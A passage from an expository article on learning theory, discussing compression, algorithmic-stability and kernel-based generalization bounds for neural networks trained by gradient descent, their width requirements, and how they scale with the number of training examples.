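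The bound's main weakness is that it applies to the compressed network, not the trained one. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a handful of signal weights, so the compressed classifier has a low test error and a small bound. But no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier, because the deleted weights are what make it fail on the negated dataset. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression, and the random noise in PAC-Bayes bounds, may succeed by removing such memorized detail.

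### Rates for gradient descent

A bound can also use the training procedure. Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If no single example changes the network much, its fit to each example must carry over to new data. A stability bound is derived by analyzing one algorithm step by step, without requiring training and test error to be close for every network in a class.

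Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, apply this to deep networks that gradient descent trains with the logistic loss. Their bound on the expected gap between test and training loss is

(2.2 / n) · (sum of the training losses over all steps).

If the training loss averages 0.2 over 500 steps, the sum is 100, and the bound for 12,000 examples is 0.018. A network that fits its data quickly has a smaller sum and therefore a smaller bound. Fitting random labels takes longer, which raises both the sum and the bound.

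In terms of weights, the gap is at most proportional to ρ²/n, where ρ is the distance from the initial weights to the nearest weights that achieve a low training loss. The other factor in this bound describes the network before training, so it does not grow with n, whereas the spectral bounds contain the norms of the trained layers. If ρ grew as n^0.4, like the distance from initialization on MNIST, the bound would fall as n^(−0.2). The test error also falls, but with more than twice the slope. This compares only the exponents, because the MNIST networks do not meet the conditions of the theorem.

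Under a further assumption, Taheri and colleagues prove a bound on the test loss proportional to 1/(γ²n), apart from logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Here γ is a margin that a linear classifier can achieve on all the training examples when its inputs are the gradients of the untrained network's output. Earlier bounds of this type for deep networks grew with the width. Adding examples cannot increase γ, because the same classifier has to separate more points. The bound therefore falls as 1/n only if γ stays constant, and it would match a slower learning curve only if γ shrank at a particular rate. Taheri and colleagues did not measure how γ changes with n.

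The guarantee requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, and full-batch gradient descent with small steps. The width must also exceed a constant times (6ρ)^(6L+4), where L is the number of hidden layers. For two hidden layers and a distance ρ of 1, this is about 2.8 trillion units times the constant. With noisy labels, the guaranteed rate slows to 1/√n and the required width is at least of the order of n^(3L+3), or 10²⁷ for 1,000 examples and two hidden layers.

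Taheri and colleagues compared the bound with measured losses for networks with two hidden layers of 250 to 600 units on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The two agreed well, but the widths are far below what the theorem seems to require, and the researchers describe the values as approximations, not verified bounds. The plots follow single training sets of 2,000 to 12,000 images over 500 steps, so they do not show whether the bound has the right slope as n grows.

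An older bound by Arora and colleagues applies to very wide networks with one hidden layer. It has the form √(2 · yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where y holds the training labels and H measures the similarity between training inputs according to the untrained network. The bound rises when labels are corrupted, and it can be computed without training. Valle-Pérez and Louis also knew of no study of how this bound changes with n. The term yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared norm of the smallest function that fits the labels exactly in a kernel method, so adding examples can never decrease it.

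Training with small steps may also miss part of what makes networks useful, because the weights stay close to their initial values. Taheri and colleagues study a problem with d input bits in which the label depends on whether two particular bits are equal. Guarantees for small steps require about d² examples, but they prove that about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough with large steps and units that square their input. A theory of learning curves for ordinary networks would probably have to cover training with large steps too.

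The last part of Nagarajan's 2021 thesis introduces a more practical method, which estimates generalization from unlabelled data without any measure of complexity. Nagarajan reports that the estimates are remarkably precise. Like a held-out test set, such a method can follow the learning curve because it uses additional data. Gastpar and colleagues object to calling a held-out estimate an explanation, since it measures the error after training and offers little insight into why the network generalizes.
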